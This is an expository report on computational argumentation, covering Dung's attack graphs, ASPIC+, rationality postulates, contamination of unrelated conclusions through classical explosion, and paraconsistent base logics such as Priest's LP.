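# Are logics that tolerate contradictions needed to model conflict in computational argumentation?

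## How argument systems represent conflict

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as a contest between arguments. A program starts from a set of claims and rules, builds the arguments they allow, works out which arguments attack which, and computes which ones a reasoner could accept together. The field grew out of the study of nonmonotonic reasoning, which uses rules of thumb whose conclusions new information can overturn. In *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, Caminada and Amgoud (2007) explain that new knowledge overturns conclusions through attacks. It never removes an argument, but it may add arguments that attack the old ones.

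Any large stock of information is likely to contain contradictions. Ulbricht's *Formal Argumentation in Symbolic AI* gives the example of a database that lists two different phone numbers for Alice, which is hardly a reason to discard everything else recorded about her. In classical logic, though, a contradiction entails every claim, and many argument systems use classical logic for their deductive steps. This raises the question of whether such systems need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, or whether arguments and attacks can limit the effects of a contradiction while the logic stays classical. Some theorists hold that arguments and attacks are already a way of tolerating contradictions, which would make a paraconsistent logic underneath them redundant.

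### Explosion

The classical principle that a contradiction entails everything goes by the name of explosion, or *ex falso quodlibet*. Write ¬p for "not p", p ∨ q for "p or q (or both)" and p ∧ q for "p and q". Let q be any claim at all. The derivation then takes two steps from two premises:

1. p (premise)
2. ¬p (premise)
3. p ∨ q (from line 1)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3)

Line 3 uses addition: if p is true, then "p or q" is true for any q. Line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism: if "p or q" and "not p" are both true, then q is true. Suppose a file records both that Alice lives in Oslo and that she does not. The first entry implies that Alice lives in Oslo or the bank is insolvent. Together with the second entry, this implies that the bank is insolvent.

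Neither step has contradictory premises. Addition needs only p, and disjunctive syllogism needs p ∨ q and ¬p, which are both true when p is false and q is true. Grooters and Prakken (2016) therefore observe in *Two Aspects of Relevance in Structured Argumentation* that a ban on reasoning from inconsistent premises does not block the derivation if it is applied one step at a time. To block it, a system has to give up addition, disjunctive syllogism, or the freedom to use the result of one as a premise of the other.

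The usual definition of validity gives the same result more directly. An inference is classically valid if no assignment of truth values makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. No assignment makes p and ¬p both true, so none makes them both true and q false. The inference from p and ¬p to q is therefore valid.

Like classical logic, intuitionistic logic and the standard modal logics are explosive, according to Arieli, Borg and colleagues (2021) in *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation*, a survey of the field. An argument system builds arguments using a base logic, which determines which conclusions follow from which premises. They define a logic broadly, as a formal language and a consequence relation with three properties: every premise follows from itself (reflexivity), extra premises never cancel a conclusion (monotonicity), and inferences can be chained together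 (transitivity). Many paraconsistent logics also meet these conditions, so they too are candidates for the base logic.

### Attack graphs

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard model of how to weigh conflicting arguments. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set A of arguments and a relation R of attacks between them, where (a, b) is in R when a attacks b. It can be drawn as a directed graph with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The model represents only which arguments attack which, not their content.

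A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument a if, for every b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Extensions, the sets of arguments that a reasoner may accept together, are admissible sets that meet some further condition.

In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is to blame for blocking negotiations. The first argues that the other's government refuses to recognise his own (i₁). The second replies that the refusal is mutual (a). The first adds that the other's government is a terrorist government (i₂), which would justify his own government's refusal. Here i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a. To find what a cautious reasoner should accept, we start with the arguments that nothing attacks, which here means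 only i₂. We then repeatedly add any argument that the set defends. Since i₂ attacks a, the only attacker of i₁, it defends i₁, so we add i₁. Nothing more can be added, and Dung calls the resulting set, {i₁, i₂}, the grounded extension.

All the usual ways of choosing extensions agree in that example. They differ on a graph of four arguments in which a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks both d and itself. An argument attacks itself when its conclusion contradicts one of its own premises.

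| Semantics | Which sets count as extensions | Extensions of this graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Conflict-free sets that contain exactly the arguments they defend | ∅, {a}, {b, d} |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | ∅ |
| Preferred | Complete extensions that no larger one contains | {a}, {b, d} |
| Stable | Conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them | {b, d} |

Every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The set {b} is admissible, because b attacks a in return, but it is not complete, because it defends d by attacking c, d's only attacker, and does not contain d. The set {a} is complete and preferred, but it is not stable, because a does not attack c. If b and d are removed, the framework has no stable extension, because c attacks itself and so cannot belong to one, and a does not attack it. Every framework has at least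 one preferred extension and exactly one grounded extension, either of which may be empty. Dung argued against the common opinion that a knowledge base without a stable extension must contain a mistake, and gave examples of meaningful problems that have no stable extension.

When there are several extensions, a reasoner can accept an argument sceptically, if it belongs to every extension, or credulously, if it belongs to at least one. A middle option is to accept a conclusion that every extension supports, even if the supporting arguments differ. Suppose one extension contains an argument for p, another contains an argument for q, and each argument can be extended to one for p ∨ q. Both extensions then support p ∨ q, even if they share no argument for it. Arieli and colleagues use separate notations for sceptical inference that requires a shared argument and sceptical inference that requires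 only a shared conclusion.

### Arguments built from rules

An abstract framework records that one argument attacks another, but not why. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) sets out in full ASPIC+, a general framework that adds this information by giving arguments an internal structure. In ASPIC+, an argument is a tree of inferences whose leaves are premises from a knowledge base. The knowledge base contains axioms, which cannot be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can. Each further step applies a rule to conclusions already reached. A strict rule, written →, guarantees its conclusion if its premises hold. A defeasible rule, written ⇒, only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion. An argument contained in a larger one is called a subargument of it.

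An opening example in *An Introduction to Formal Argumentation Theory* (Caminada 2019), a dialogue devised by Henry Prakken, shows which parts of an argument can be attacked. Paul says that his car is very safe because it has an airbag. In ASPIC+, this is an ordinary premise, *airbag*, followed by a defeasible rule, *airbag ⇒ safe*. Olga grants that the car has an airbag but denies that this makes it safe, because newspapers have reported cases in which airbags did not work. Her reply is an undercutting attack, which targets the step from the premise to the conclusion without disputing the premise or giving a reason to think the car dangerous. To express such attacks, ASPIC+ gives each defeasible rule a name in the language, so that an argument can conclude that the rule does not apply.

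Olga could have attacked Paul's argument in two other ways. She could have produced a garage invoice showing that a mechanic had removed the airbag, which would contradict his premise (an undermining attack). Or she could have argued that the car is not safe because its brakes are worn, which would contradict his conclusion without disputing the airbag or its relevance to safety (a rebutting attack). If her argument ends in a defeasible rule, Paul's argument also rebuts hers.

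All these attacks target a fallible part of an argument. No argument in ASPIC+ can directly attack the conclusion of a strict rule. Modgil and Prakken defend this restriction by appealing to the meaning of deduction. If the premises guarantee the conclusion, they argue, anyone who rejects the conclusion must disagree with a premise or an earlier defeasible step. They also let an argument attack only with its final conclusion. An argument that Tweety the penguin does not fly attacks the argument that Tweety flies, but its extension to "Tweety has no wings" does not, because nobody would raise wings as the objection. A rebutting or undermining attack ordinarily succeeds, and is then called a defeat, only if the attacking argument is not weaker than its target. Undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences. The arguments and their defeats then form one of Dung's graphs, and any of his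 semantics can be used to identify its extensions.

Strict rules may encode knowledge of a subject, such as the rule that bachelors are not married, or they may come from a logic, called the base logic. Grooters and Prakken define strict rules as corresponding to a logic L when they are exactly the rules S → φ for which S is a finite set of formulas and φ follows from S in L. If L is classical, the strict rules include p → p ∨ q and the rule from p ∨ q and ¬p to q, along with the direct rule from p and ¬p to any q. If L is paraconsistent, that last rule is absent, and at least one ingredient of its derivation must be absent too. The choice of L does not affect the defeasible rules.

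A simpler family of systems has no defeasible rules, so all the uncertainty is in the premises. In the systems that Arieli and colleagues call logic-based, an argument is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a finite set of premises and φ is a conclusion that follows from Γ in the base logic. Many versions with classical logic also require Γ to be consistent and to contain no premise that is unnecessary for deriving φ.

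### Structural conflict

This report uses "structural conflict", which is not an established term, to mean conflict that follows from the form of claims and the rules that link them. It arises between a claim and its negation, or among several claims that jointly entail a contradiction. The opposite is stipulated conflict. Anyone who draws a Dung graph may add an arrow from a to b for any reason or none, and the general form of ASPIC+ lets a designer declare two formulas contrary even though neither is the negation of the other. Disputes about the base logic do not bear on stipulated conflict, because no inference produced it.

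The phone numbers in Ulbricht's database show why the rules belong in the definition. "Alice's number is 555-0101" and "Alice's number is 555-0199" do not contradict each other on their own, since many people have two phones. They conflict once the system has a strict rule that each person has exactly one number. Undercutting is a marginal case, because Olga's newspaper reports are compatible with everything Paul concludes and conflict only with the unstated claim that his rule applies to this case.

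A structural conflict may involve two or more claims. Suppose a rota has three entries: Ann is on the night shift (p), Ben is on the night shift (q), and at least one of them is off (¬p ∨ ¬q). Any two of these entries can be true together, but not all three. Amgoud and Besnard (2013), in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*, call such a set a minimal conflict, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any one member makes it consistent. A pairwise clash is a minimal conflict with two members, and a joint clash is one with three or more.

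Argument systems have trouble representing joint clashes because an arrow in Dung's graph runs from one argument to one other. Amgoud and Besnard work through an example equivalent to the rota, in which two arguments attack each other whenever their conclusions are each other's negations. Three arguments simply assert p, q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. Each has an attacker; for instance, q and ¬p ∨ ¬q together yield an argument for ¬p, which attacks the assertion of p. But because attacks are mutual, each assertion attacks its own attackers in return. The three assertions therefore form an admissible set, even though their conclusions are jointly inconsistent. Amgoud and Besnard prove that every symmetric attack relation fails in the same way when the knowledge base contains a minimal conflict of more than two members. Their proof assumes that arguments attack each other only where their premises are jointly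 inconsistent, and that the logic can express any two formulas as one, as classical logic does with "and".

A one-directional attack on premises avoids this problem. Arieli and colleagues start with the claims {p, q, ¬p ∨ ¬q, r} and let an argument attack any other that has a premise whose negation is equivalent to the attacker's conclusion. A separate kind of attack rules out arguments with inconsistent premises. The argument from q and ¬p ∨ ¬q to ¬p now attacks every argument that uses p as a premise. The bare assertion of p cannot attack it back, because p does not contradict either of its premises alone. Defending p therefore requires a second claim, since p and q together refute ¬p ∨ ¬q, and p together with ¬p ∨ ¬q refutes q. There are three preferred extensions, each of which gives up one of the three conflicting claims. The claim r, which is not part of the conflict, belongs to all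 three and to the grounded extension.

### Maximal consistent subsets

The claims that survive in those three extensions are {p, q, r}, {p, ¬p ∨ ¬q, r} and {q, ¬p ∨ ¬q, r}. Each is a maximal consistent subset of the stock, meaning that it is consistent and adding any other member of the stock would create a contradiction. The smaller stock {p, ¬p, q} has two maximal consistent subsets, {p, q} and {¬p, q}. Reasoning from such subsets is also a separate method of handling inconsistency, which Rescher and Manor proposed in 1970, before Dung's graphs.

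As with extensions, one has to decide how to draw conclusions from several subsets. The strictest policy is to reason only from the claims that all the subsets share, which in the smaller example leaves q. A more generous policy is to accept whatever follows from every subset taken separately. With the stock {p ∧ q, ¬p ∧ q}, the subsets share no claims, so the strictest policy yields only logical truths, while the more generous one also yields q. The most permissive policy is to accept whatever follows from at least one subset. In either example this allows both p and ¬p, but never a conclusion that needs the two together.

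The method's results depend on how the claims are written. Amgoud and Besnard consider a stock with two entries, x and ¬x ∧ y, where x stands for "it is sunny" and y for "the temperature is 18 degrees". Neither entry contradicts y, but y does not follow from the subset {x}, so even the more generous policy drops it. If the second entry is split into two claims, ¬x and y, the method keeps y.

### The closure and consistency postulates

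Dung's definitions guarantee that no accepted argument attacks another, but the failure of symmetric attacks has already shown that the accepted conclusions may still not make sense together. Caminada and Amgoud proposed conditions that the output of any rule-based system should meet, modeled on the postulates logicians use to judge theories of belief revision. Let E be an extension, and let the strict closure of a set of claims be everything one can derive from it by repeatedly applying strict rules.

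- Subargument closure: if E contains an argument, it contains all the subarguments of that argument.
- Strict closure: the conclusions of E already include everything in their strict closure.
- Direct consistency: the conclusions of E do not include both a claim and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: the strict closure of the conclusions of E does not include both a claim and its negation.

Caminada and Amgoud list only the last three as postulates and prove subargument closure as a property of the system they study. Later work, including Grooters and Prakken's, lists all four together. Indirect consistency implies direct consistency, and strict closure together with direct consistency implies indirect consistency. Later authors added two postulates, non-interference and crash-resistance, which concern whether a contradiction spreads to unrelated matters.

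An example about a man named John shows why the original conditions are needed. John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, so presumably he is married. He often stays out late with his friends, so presumably he is a bachelor. Two strict rules say that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor does not. In the early version of ASPIC that Caminada and Amgoud examined, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, and neither is in the grounded extension. But nothing attacks the arguments for "married" and "bachelor", so the system accepts both. Direct consistency holds, because neither claim is the negation of the other. Strict closure fails, because the system accepts "married" but not "has a wife". Indirect consistency also fails, because applying the two strict rules to the output produces a contradiction.

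Other systems of the time had the same defect or a similar one. Prakken and Sartor's system handled the John example correctly because it checked whether strict rules could lead two arguments to opposite conclusions. But it wrongly accepted two presumptions, b and e, along with an established fact c, when b and e were each consistent with c but together strictly implied its negation.

In John's case the repair has two parts. The first adds the contrapositives of the strict rules: whoever has a wife is not a bachelor, and whoever has none is not married. The argument from the ring then extends to "not a bachelor" and attacks the presumption that John is one, while the argument from the late nights attacks the presumption that he is married. This is enough under grounded semantics, where the system accepts neither presumption. It is not enough under preferred semantics if "bachelor" can attack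 "not a bachelor" in return, because the two presumptions can then defend each other and appear in the same extension. The second part of the repair therefore forbids attacks on the conclusion of a strict step. With both parts in place there are two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and has a wife and one in which he is a bachelor and has none.

ASPIC+ adopted this solution. Modgil and Prakken prove that all four conditions hold if the strict rules include their contrapositives, the axioms are consistent under the strict rules, and the ordering of arguments by strength is reasonable in a sense they define. Classical logic automatically supplies the contrapositives, which is a good reason to use it as the source of strict rules. But Caminada and Amgoud noticed that it also supplies the rule from p and ¬p to ¬q, so two arguments that disagree about p can combine into an argument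 against any q.

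## How one contradiction can disable unrelated arguments

Caminada's *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems* (2005) illustrates the effect of such a combined argument with a dispute over a cup of coffee. John says that the coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it does not, and a weather forecaster predicts rain. People usually tell the truth, so there is a presumption in favour of each statement. John's and Mary's statements cancel each other out, but neither bears on the weather, so a sensible reasoner would still expect rain. A system with classical strict rules, however, may accept none of the three statements.

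### The coffee and the forecast

Let q stand for "there is sugar in the coffee" and s for "it will rain". That the three people made their statements is a matter of record, so these facts are axioms and nothing can attack them. Four arguments matter:

- J: John says q ⇒ q
- M: Mary says ¬q ⇒ ¬q
- F: the forecaster says s ⇒ s
- C: J, M → ¬s

C applies the classical rule that a contradiction entails anything. J and M rebut each other, and both attack C, which contains them as subarguments. C rebuts F, because F ends in a defeasible rule, but F cannot rebut C, because C ends in a strict one. Suppose for now that the four arguments are equally strong, so every attack succeeds.

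The grounded extension starts from the three recorded facts and whatever follows from them by strict rules alone, because nothing attacks these arguments. None of them attacks J, M or C, so they cannot defend J against M, M against J, or F against C. The construction therefore stops without a conclusion about the coffee or the weather, although only the lack of a conclusion about the coffee is reasonable.

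Preferred semantics gives a better result. A set that contains J attacks M, and therefore also attacks C, which depends on M. This defends F. One preferred extension therefore contains J and F, and by the same reasoning the other contains M and F. Both are also stable. Since F is in both extensions, a sceptical reasoner will expect rain but reach no conclusion about the sugar.

Since s can be any claim, a single deadlock under grounded semantics threatens every presumption in the knowledge base. Grooters and Prakken, who present the example in abstract form, add that such deadlocks are very common. Differences in strength reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose an argument is only as strong as its weakest defeasible rule. If Mary is more reliable than John, M defeats J and C, and the forecast is accepted. If the two are equally reliable, the forecast is accepted only if the forecaster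 is more reliable than they are.

### The detour through "or"

An obvious remedy is to forbid strict rules from taking contradictory claims as their input. This removes C, but the system can still reach ¬s in two steps:

- J′: J → q ∨ ¬s
- C′: J′, M → ¬s

These steps are addition and disjunctive syllogism, neither of which breaks the ban. C′ still contains J and M, so it has the same attackers as C and attacks the same target, and both computations give the same results as before. An effective ban would have to require the whole argument, including its subarguments, to be consistent.

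### Pollock's two remedies

Grooters and Prakken trace the problem to work that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1994 and 1995, but it already appears, including the detour, in his 1991 paper *Self-Defeating Arguments*. There, Pollock evaluated arguments in a series of levels. At level 0 every argument is "in". At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reasoner may rely on an argument that stays in from some level onwards. In the coffee example, J and M are in at level 0, out at level 1, in again at level 2, and so on. C′ alternates with them and makes F alternate too, so the forecast never settles.

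Pollock considered C′ defective in itself because one part of it defeats another. He therefore ruled that such self-defeating arguments are out at every level, which leaves no argument attacking F.

The ruling causes trouble in another of his examples. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, so presumably it does look pink, and presumably it is pink. But Robert is known to become unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so the argument concludes that he is unreliable here, which undercuts its own first step. If the reasoner discards only the full argument, the shorter argument that the elephant is pink survives. This violates what was later called strict closure, because that surviving conclusion and the known fact about Robert strictly entail the discarded conclusion that he is unreliable.

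In 1991 Pollock handled the elephant example by adding another kind of defeat. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he judged that such restrictions were becoming "increasingly ad hoc" and replaced them with multiple labellings. A labelling marks each step of reasoning as defeated or undefeated. A step is undefeated if all the steps it rests on are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. It is defeated if some step it rests on is defeated or some defeater is undefeated. A conclusion is justified if every labelling marks it as undefeated.

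The coffee example has two labellings, one in which John's argument is undefeated and one in which Mary's is. C′ relies on both witnesses' statements, so it is defeated in both labellings and the forecast is undefeated in both, without any special rule about self-defeat.

Some cases have no complete labelling. Suppose Jones calls Smith unreliable, Smith calls Robertson unreliable, and Robertson calls Jones unreliable. If we trust Jones, we must distrust Smith. We then have no reason to distrust Robertson, who calls Jones unreliable. Any other starting point leads to a similar contradiction. Pollock therefore allowed labellings to leave some arguments unlabelled, but only when there was no consistent way to label them. According to Grooters and Prakken, later work proved this method equivalent to preferred semantics.

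### Caminada's counterexample

Pollock believed that multiple labellings had solved the problem. Caminada showed that they had not, with an example that exploits the gaps. John and Mary still disagree about the sugar, but now each of them also says, "I am unreliable." A further axiom states that if a person is unreliable, the rule that takes us from their saying something to its being true does not apply. John's new statement gives rise to three arguments:

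- U: John says that he is unreliable ⇒ John is unreliable
- V: U → the rule does not apply to what John says about himself
- W: U → the rule does not apply to what John says about the sugar

Mary's statement yields three matching arguments. V undercuts U. Since V and W both contain U, V also undercuts W and itself. W undercuts J.

No extension can contain V, because V attacks itself. An extension that contains U must attack V. Apart from V itself, only explosive arguments built from J and M together attack V, and an extension containing one of those would also have to contain J and M, which attack each other. So no extension can contain U, or W, which depends on U. But no extension attacks W either, so W still blocks J. Mary's counterpart of W blocks M in the same way. Since no extension can contain J or M, none attacks C, and C blocks the forecast.

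The only preferred extension is now the grounded extension, which consists of the recorded facts and their strict consequences. There is no stable extension, because a stable extension would have to attack V.

| Semantics | John and Mary disagree | They also call themselves unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Forecast lost | Forecast lost |
| Preferred | Forecast in both extensions | Forecast lost |
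| Stable | Forecast in both extensions | No extension exists |

A reasoner may well refuse to believe anything John and Mary say after such an admission. The objection is that the forecaster, who made no such admission, also loses credibility. Under preferred semantics, the forecast had survived only because each extension contained one side's argument about the coffee, and the self-defeating arguments prevent this. Caminada reports that the example has the same effect when translated into Pollock's own system. He imagines a robot that reasons in Pollock's way and loses all its presumptions at once when people feed it a few carefully chosen sentences. He concludes that changing the semantics cannot solve the problem by itself.

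### Non-interference and crash-resistance

Caminada also objected to how researchers worked. Pollock had tested his new system on an example without asking which general property the example violated. *Semi-Stable Semantics* (2012), by Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne, defines two such properties, drawing on the aims of paraconsistent logic. The definitions are meant to cover almost any formalism, so they assume only a set of atoms (the basic claims), formulas built from them, and a function Cn. For a knowledge base K, Cn(K) is the collection of its outcomes, with one set of conclusions for each extension. Two knowledge bases are disjoint if they share no atoms. Cn(K)|A denotes the outcomes of K after removing every formula that contains an atom outside the set A.

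- Non-interference: for all disjoint K₁ and K₂, Cn(K₁)|atoms(K₁) = Cn(K₁ ∪ K₂)|atoms(K₁), and likewise with K₁ and K₂ exchanged.
- Crash-resistance: no knowledge base is contaminating. K₁ is contaminating if it leaves some atoms unused and Cn(K₁) = Cn(K₁ ∪ K₂) for every K₂ disjoint from it.

Non-interference means that unrelated information does not affect the conclusions about a subject. Caminada and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system with two patients who have nothing in common, where the reasoning about one patient should not affect the reasoning about the other. A contaminating knowledge base is a more severe violation of this property, because it makes all unrelated information irrelevant when the two are combined.

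The coffee example violates non-interference under grounded semantics. Let K₁ hold the forecaster's statement and the rule for inferring s from it, and let K₂ hold the corresponding statements and rules for John and Mary. K₁ alone yields s, but K₁ ∪ K₂ does not. K₂ is not contaminating, however, because if we add an unrelated axiom, such as that the café is closed, it still appears among the conclusions.

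Classical logic violates crash-resistance because the set {p, ¬p} entails every formula, so adding unrelated premises changes nothing. But a crash does not require a contradiction. *Postulates for Paraconsistent Reasoning and Fault Tolerant Logic Programming* (Caminada and Ben-Naim, 2007) considers a logic program with the single rule *a ← not a*, which makes *a* true if *a* is not true. The program has no stable model, and adding unrelated rules never gives it one. John's remark about himself has the same effect on an argument system under stable semantics, even if Mary never speaks. Replacing the base logic with a paraconsistent one would not prevent this, because the argument that undercuts itself does not depend on explosion.

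Non-interference implies crash-resistance in any formalism where, for every non-empty set of atoms, there are two knowledge bases that use exactly those atoms and have different outcomes for them. Suppose K₁ is contaminating, and choose two such knowledge bases that use only atoms K₁ does not. Merging either one with K₁ gives the same outcome as K₁ alone. Their outcomes differed before the merge, so K₁ has changed at least one of them, which violates non-interference.

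The converse is false. Caminada and colleagues cite OSCAR, the automated reasoner in which Pollock implemented his theory, as crash-resistant but open to interference. The robot does not crash by this definition, because it loses its presumptions but keeps its recorded facts and their deductive consequences. In 2005, however, Caminada had called this outcome "a total crash".

These properties, together with closure, direct consistency and indirect consistency, are the five postulates that Cramer and Friese (2026) use to compare systems in the ASPIC family in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*. They find that earlier systems satisfied all five only by leaving out other features. For example, one did not support preferences, and another ignored undercutting attacks and used only grounded semantics.

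### When the problem arises

Whether a contradiction can disable unrelated arguments depends on the system's strict rules. Grooters and Prakken call a system trivialising if any knowledge base that contains a claim and its negation allows a strict argument for every formula. A few rules about a particular subject do not make a system trivialising. For example, the marriage rules and their contrapositives yield "not a bachelor" and "not married" from "has a wife" and "has no wife", but they yield nothing about an unrelated subject such as rain.

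Contraposition is harmless for the marriage rules, but not in a complete logic. Grooters and Prakken, in *Combining Paraconsistent Logic with Argumentation* (2014), cite a proof by Dung and Thang that any monotonic logic closed under contraposition is explosive. In a monotonic logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so q follows from q together with any statement s. Contraposition lets us swap the premise s with the conclusion q and negate both, so ¬s follows from q and ¬q. The marriage rules avoid this because they include no rules like q, s → q, where the conclusion is already a premise.

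This creates a dilemma, because contraposition was also the standard way to keep accepted conclusions consistent. A paraconsistent base logic cannot use unrestricted contraposition, so its advocates must secure consistency in some other way.

The problem can arise without defeasible rules. Assumption-based argumentation has only strict rules and places all uncertainty in its premises, called assumptions. Grooters and Prakken consider the assumptions p, ¬p and s with classical rules. Together, p and ¬p form an argument for ¬s, which attacks s. Grooters and Prakken write that this keeps s out of every extension, but that is true only of the grounded extension. The assumption p attacks the combined argument on its premise ¬p, so a preferred extension that contains p also contains s, as does one that contains ¬p. With other strict rules, the problem may not arise.

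Borg and Straßer (2018), in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation*, give a general condition for non-interference in systems where arguments attack each other's premises and all have equal strength. They call a logic pre-relevant if deriving a conclusion never requires premises that share no atoms with the conclusion or the other premises. Classical logic is not pre-relevant, because "it will rain" follows from p and ¬p but not from an empty set of premises. If the logic is pre-relevant and each attack derives the negation of a single premise, non-interference holds under grounded, complete and preferred semantics. It can still fail under stable semantics, because an odd cycle of attacks may leave the system with no stable extension.

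Classical logic passes the test if arguments may use only consistent premises. Borg and Straßer also show that unrestricted classical logic is safe if an argument can attack several premises jointly. The formula ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is a logical truth, so the argument for it needs no premises and has no attackers. This argument defeats every argument whose premises include both p and ¬p. ASPIC+ has no comparable attack because its arguments can attack only one premise or one defeasible step at a time. The formula ¬(q ∧ ¬q) does not negate either witness's conclusion, so the argument for it cannot remove C.

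### Why not settle for fewer rules?

If a few domain rules are safe, a designer could avoid the problem by using only those rules. Grooters and Prakken concede that this may be enough for many applications, but they argue that a full theory of argumentation has to cover the general case, in which people combine presumptions with whatever deductions their premises allow. They also think it unwise to drop defeasible rules in favour of pure classical logic, which they consider too strong to model every form of defeasible reasoning.

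Caminada's reason for generating strict rules from classical entailment is more practical. An automated reasoner should draw the consequences of what it accepts without leaving part of the work to its user. A hand-written list of strict rules is likely to have gaps, which classical entailment would fill.

Caminada and colleagues also require backward compatibility, meaning that a repaired formalism should give the same results as the original wherever the original was not contaminated. Many paraconsistent logics fail this condition, including Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, in which a reasoner may have been told that a claim is true, that it is false, both, or neither. Caminada and Ben-Naim point out that this logic does not allow the inference from α and ¬α ∨ β to β, even when the premises are consistent. This blocks the inference from the coffee to the weather, but it also stops someone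 who knows that Ann or Ben is on duty, and that Ann is not, from concluding that Ben is.

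## The case for reasoning in a logic that tolerates contradictions

Advocates of paraconsistent logic know that many of their systems, like Belnap's, block the inference that Ben is on duty. They think explosion is worse, and they have several ways to recover the inference.

### Motives for tolerance

In 1977 Belnap described a computer that answers questions by making deductions from the data its users have stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives two reasons to expect contradictions in that data: operators make mistakes when entering it, and sources disagree. Programmers can try to remove the contradictions first, but no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood once the language includes words like "all" and "some". Some contradictions will therefore stay hidden, and a classical reasoner may derive an answer from one of them without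 anyone noticing.

Removing a contradiction can also lose information. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024) explain in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* that affirmation and denial are independent on Belnap's approach. One source may affirm a claim that another denies, and a claim may also be neither affirmed nor denied. Suppose one blood test finds an infection and another finds none. If a program deletes both results, the patient's file looks as if nobody had done a test, although a doctor would treat conflicting results differently from no results. Deleting only one result requires a reason to distrust that test, and the file may not contain such a reason.

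The paradox of the preface has no obvious claim to delete. The author of a long book has researched each of its claims, A₁ to Aₙ, and believes them all. But she knows that no book of that length is free of errors, so she also believes ¬(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ). Her beliefs form a joint clash, like the three entries in the rota, except that she has good evidence for each of them.

Explosion also poorly describes what people are committed to when they disagree. Stanisław Jaśkowski, who published a pioneering paraconsistent logic in 1948, started from a discussion in which each participant may be consistent although the group is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* illustrates this with one person who wants wealth distributed equally and another who thinks people should keep what they earn. Their disagreement does not commit the group to every claim. The same article borrows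 an example from Mark Colyvan. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, so by explosion the Riemann hypothesis is true, but Colyvan points out that nobody has offered this as a proof.

Philosophers disagree about whether such cases count against explosion as a law of logic. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, sets out the argument that they do. It holds that logic sets standards for correct reasoning, and that ordinary people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs but may not believe anything they please, so logic should not include explosion. Steinberger finds that such arguments probably fail, because they need a principle connecting what follows from a person's beliefs with what that person should believe, and a classical logician can reply that someone whose beliefs entail an absurdity should give up one of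 those beliefs. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, defends one version against Steinberger's criticisms. According to *explosion and reasoning*, Pinder and another critic, Caret, rely on the modest principle that if you believe some premises, you have a defeasible reason to believe whatever they entail.

That principle is controversial as an account of belief, but it closely describes how an argument system works. When ASPIC+ uses classical strict rules, it builds an argument for whatever the available conclusions entail, and that argument can attack others. This is why grounded semantics does not accept the forecast in the coffee example. The classical logician's reply is therefore less helpful to a programmer, who still has to stop the program from using the unwanted argument.

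Décio Krause objects that people handle contradictions without changing their logic. When they find one, they simply avoid reasoning any further from it. Arenhart and Melo (2025) summarise his view, which draws on cases such as the contradictions in the early calculus, in *Presentation of the Special Issue of Principia*. However, this strategy works only for contradictions that someone has noticed. A program also needs an explicit rule about which inferences to avoid, and a paraconsistent logic is one way to supply it.

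### Tolerance without true contradictions

Reasoning in a paraconsistent logic does not commit anyone to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. A paraconsistent logic rejects explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every claim, and one can reject that principle while holding that every contradiction is false. The dialetheist's best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Dialetheists accept that it is both, and they ordinarily adopt a paraconsistent logic so that they don't have to accept every other claim as well.

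Arenhart and Melo report a classification of three positions by the philosopher Jc Beall. Weak paraconsistentists use models with contradictions as mathematical tools and deny that any contradiction could be true. Strong paraconsistentists think that some contradictions could be true but that none actually is. Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true. Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues defend an epistemic reading, on which contradictions in theories and belief systems come from conflicting evidence.

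Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, take temporary contradictions as the typical case. Faulty instruments, unfinished theories and mistakes produce contradictions that later work may resolve. Changes to a database's rules can also produce contradictions. For example, if its managers decide that each person may have only one phone number, old entries that were compatible become contradictory.

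None of the motives above requires any contradiction to be true. John and Mary can contradict each other about the coffee even though only one of them is right. The designers of an argument system can therefore use a paraconsistent base logic while accepting only the weakest of Beall's positions.

### LP: true, false or both

Graham Priest's 1979 Logic of Paradox (LP) has three truth values: true (T), false (F) and both true and false (B). Its truth tables for "not", "and" and "or" match the classical ones wherever B does not occur.

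| p | ¬p | p ∧ q, if q is T | p ∧ q, if q is B | p ∧ q, if q is F | p ∨ q, if q is T | p ∨ q, if q is B | p ∨ q, if q is F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | B | F | T | T | T |
| B | B | B | B | F | T | B | B |
| F | T | F | F | F | T | B | F |

A sentence holds if its value is T or B, since in either case it is at least true. An inference is valid if its conclusion holds under every assignment of values that makes all its premises hold.

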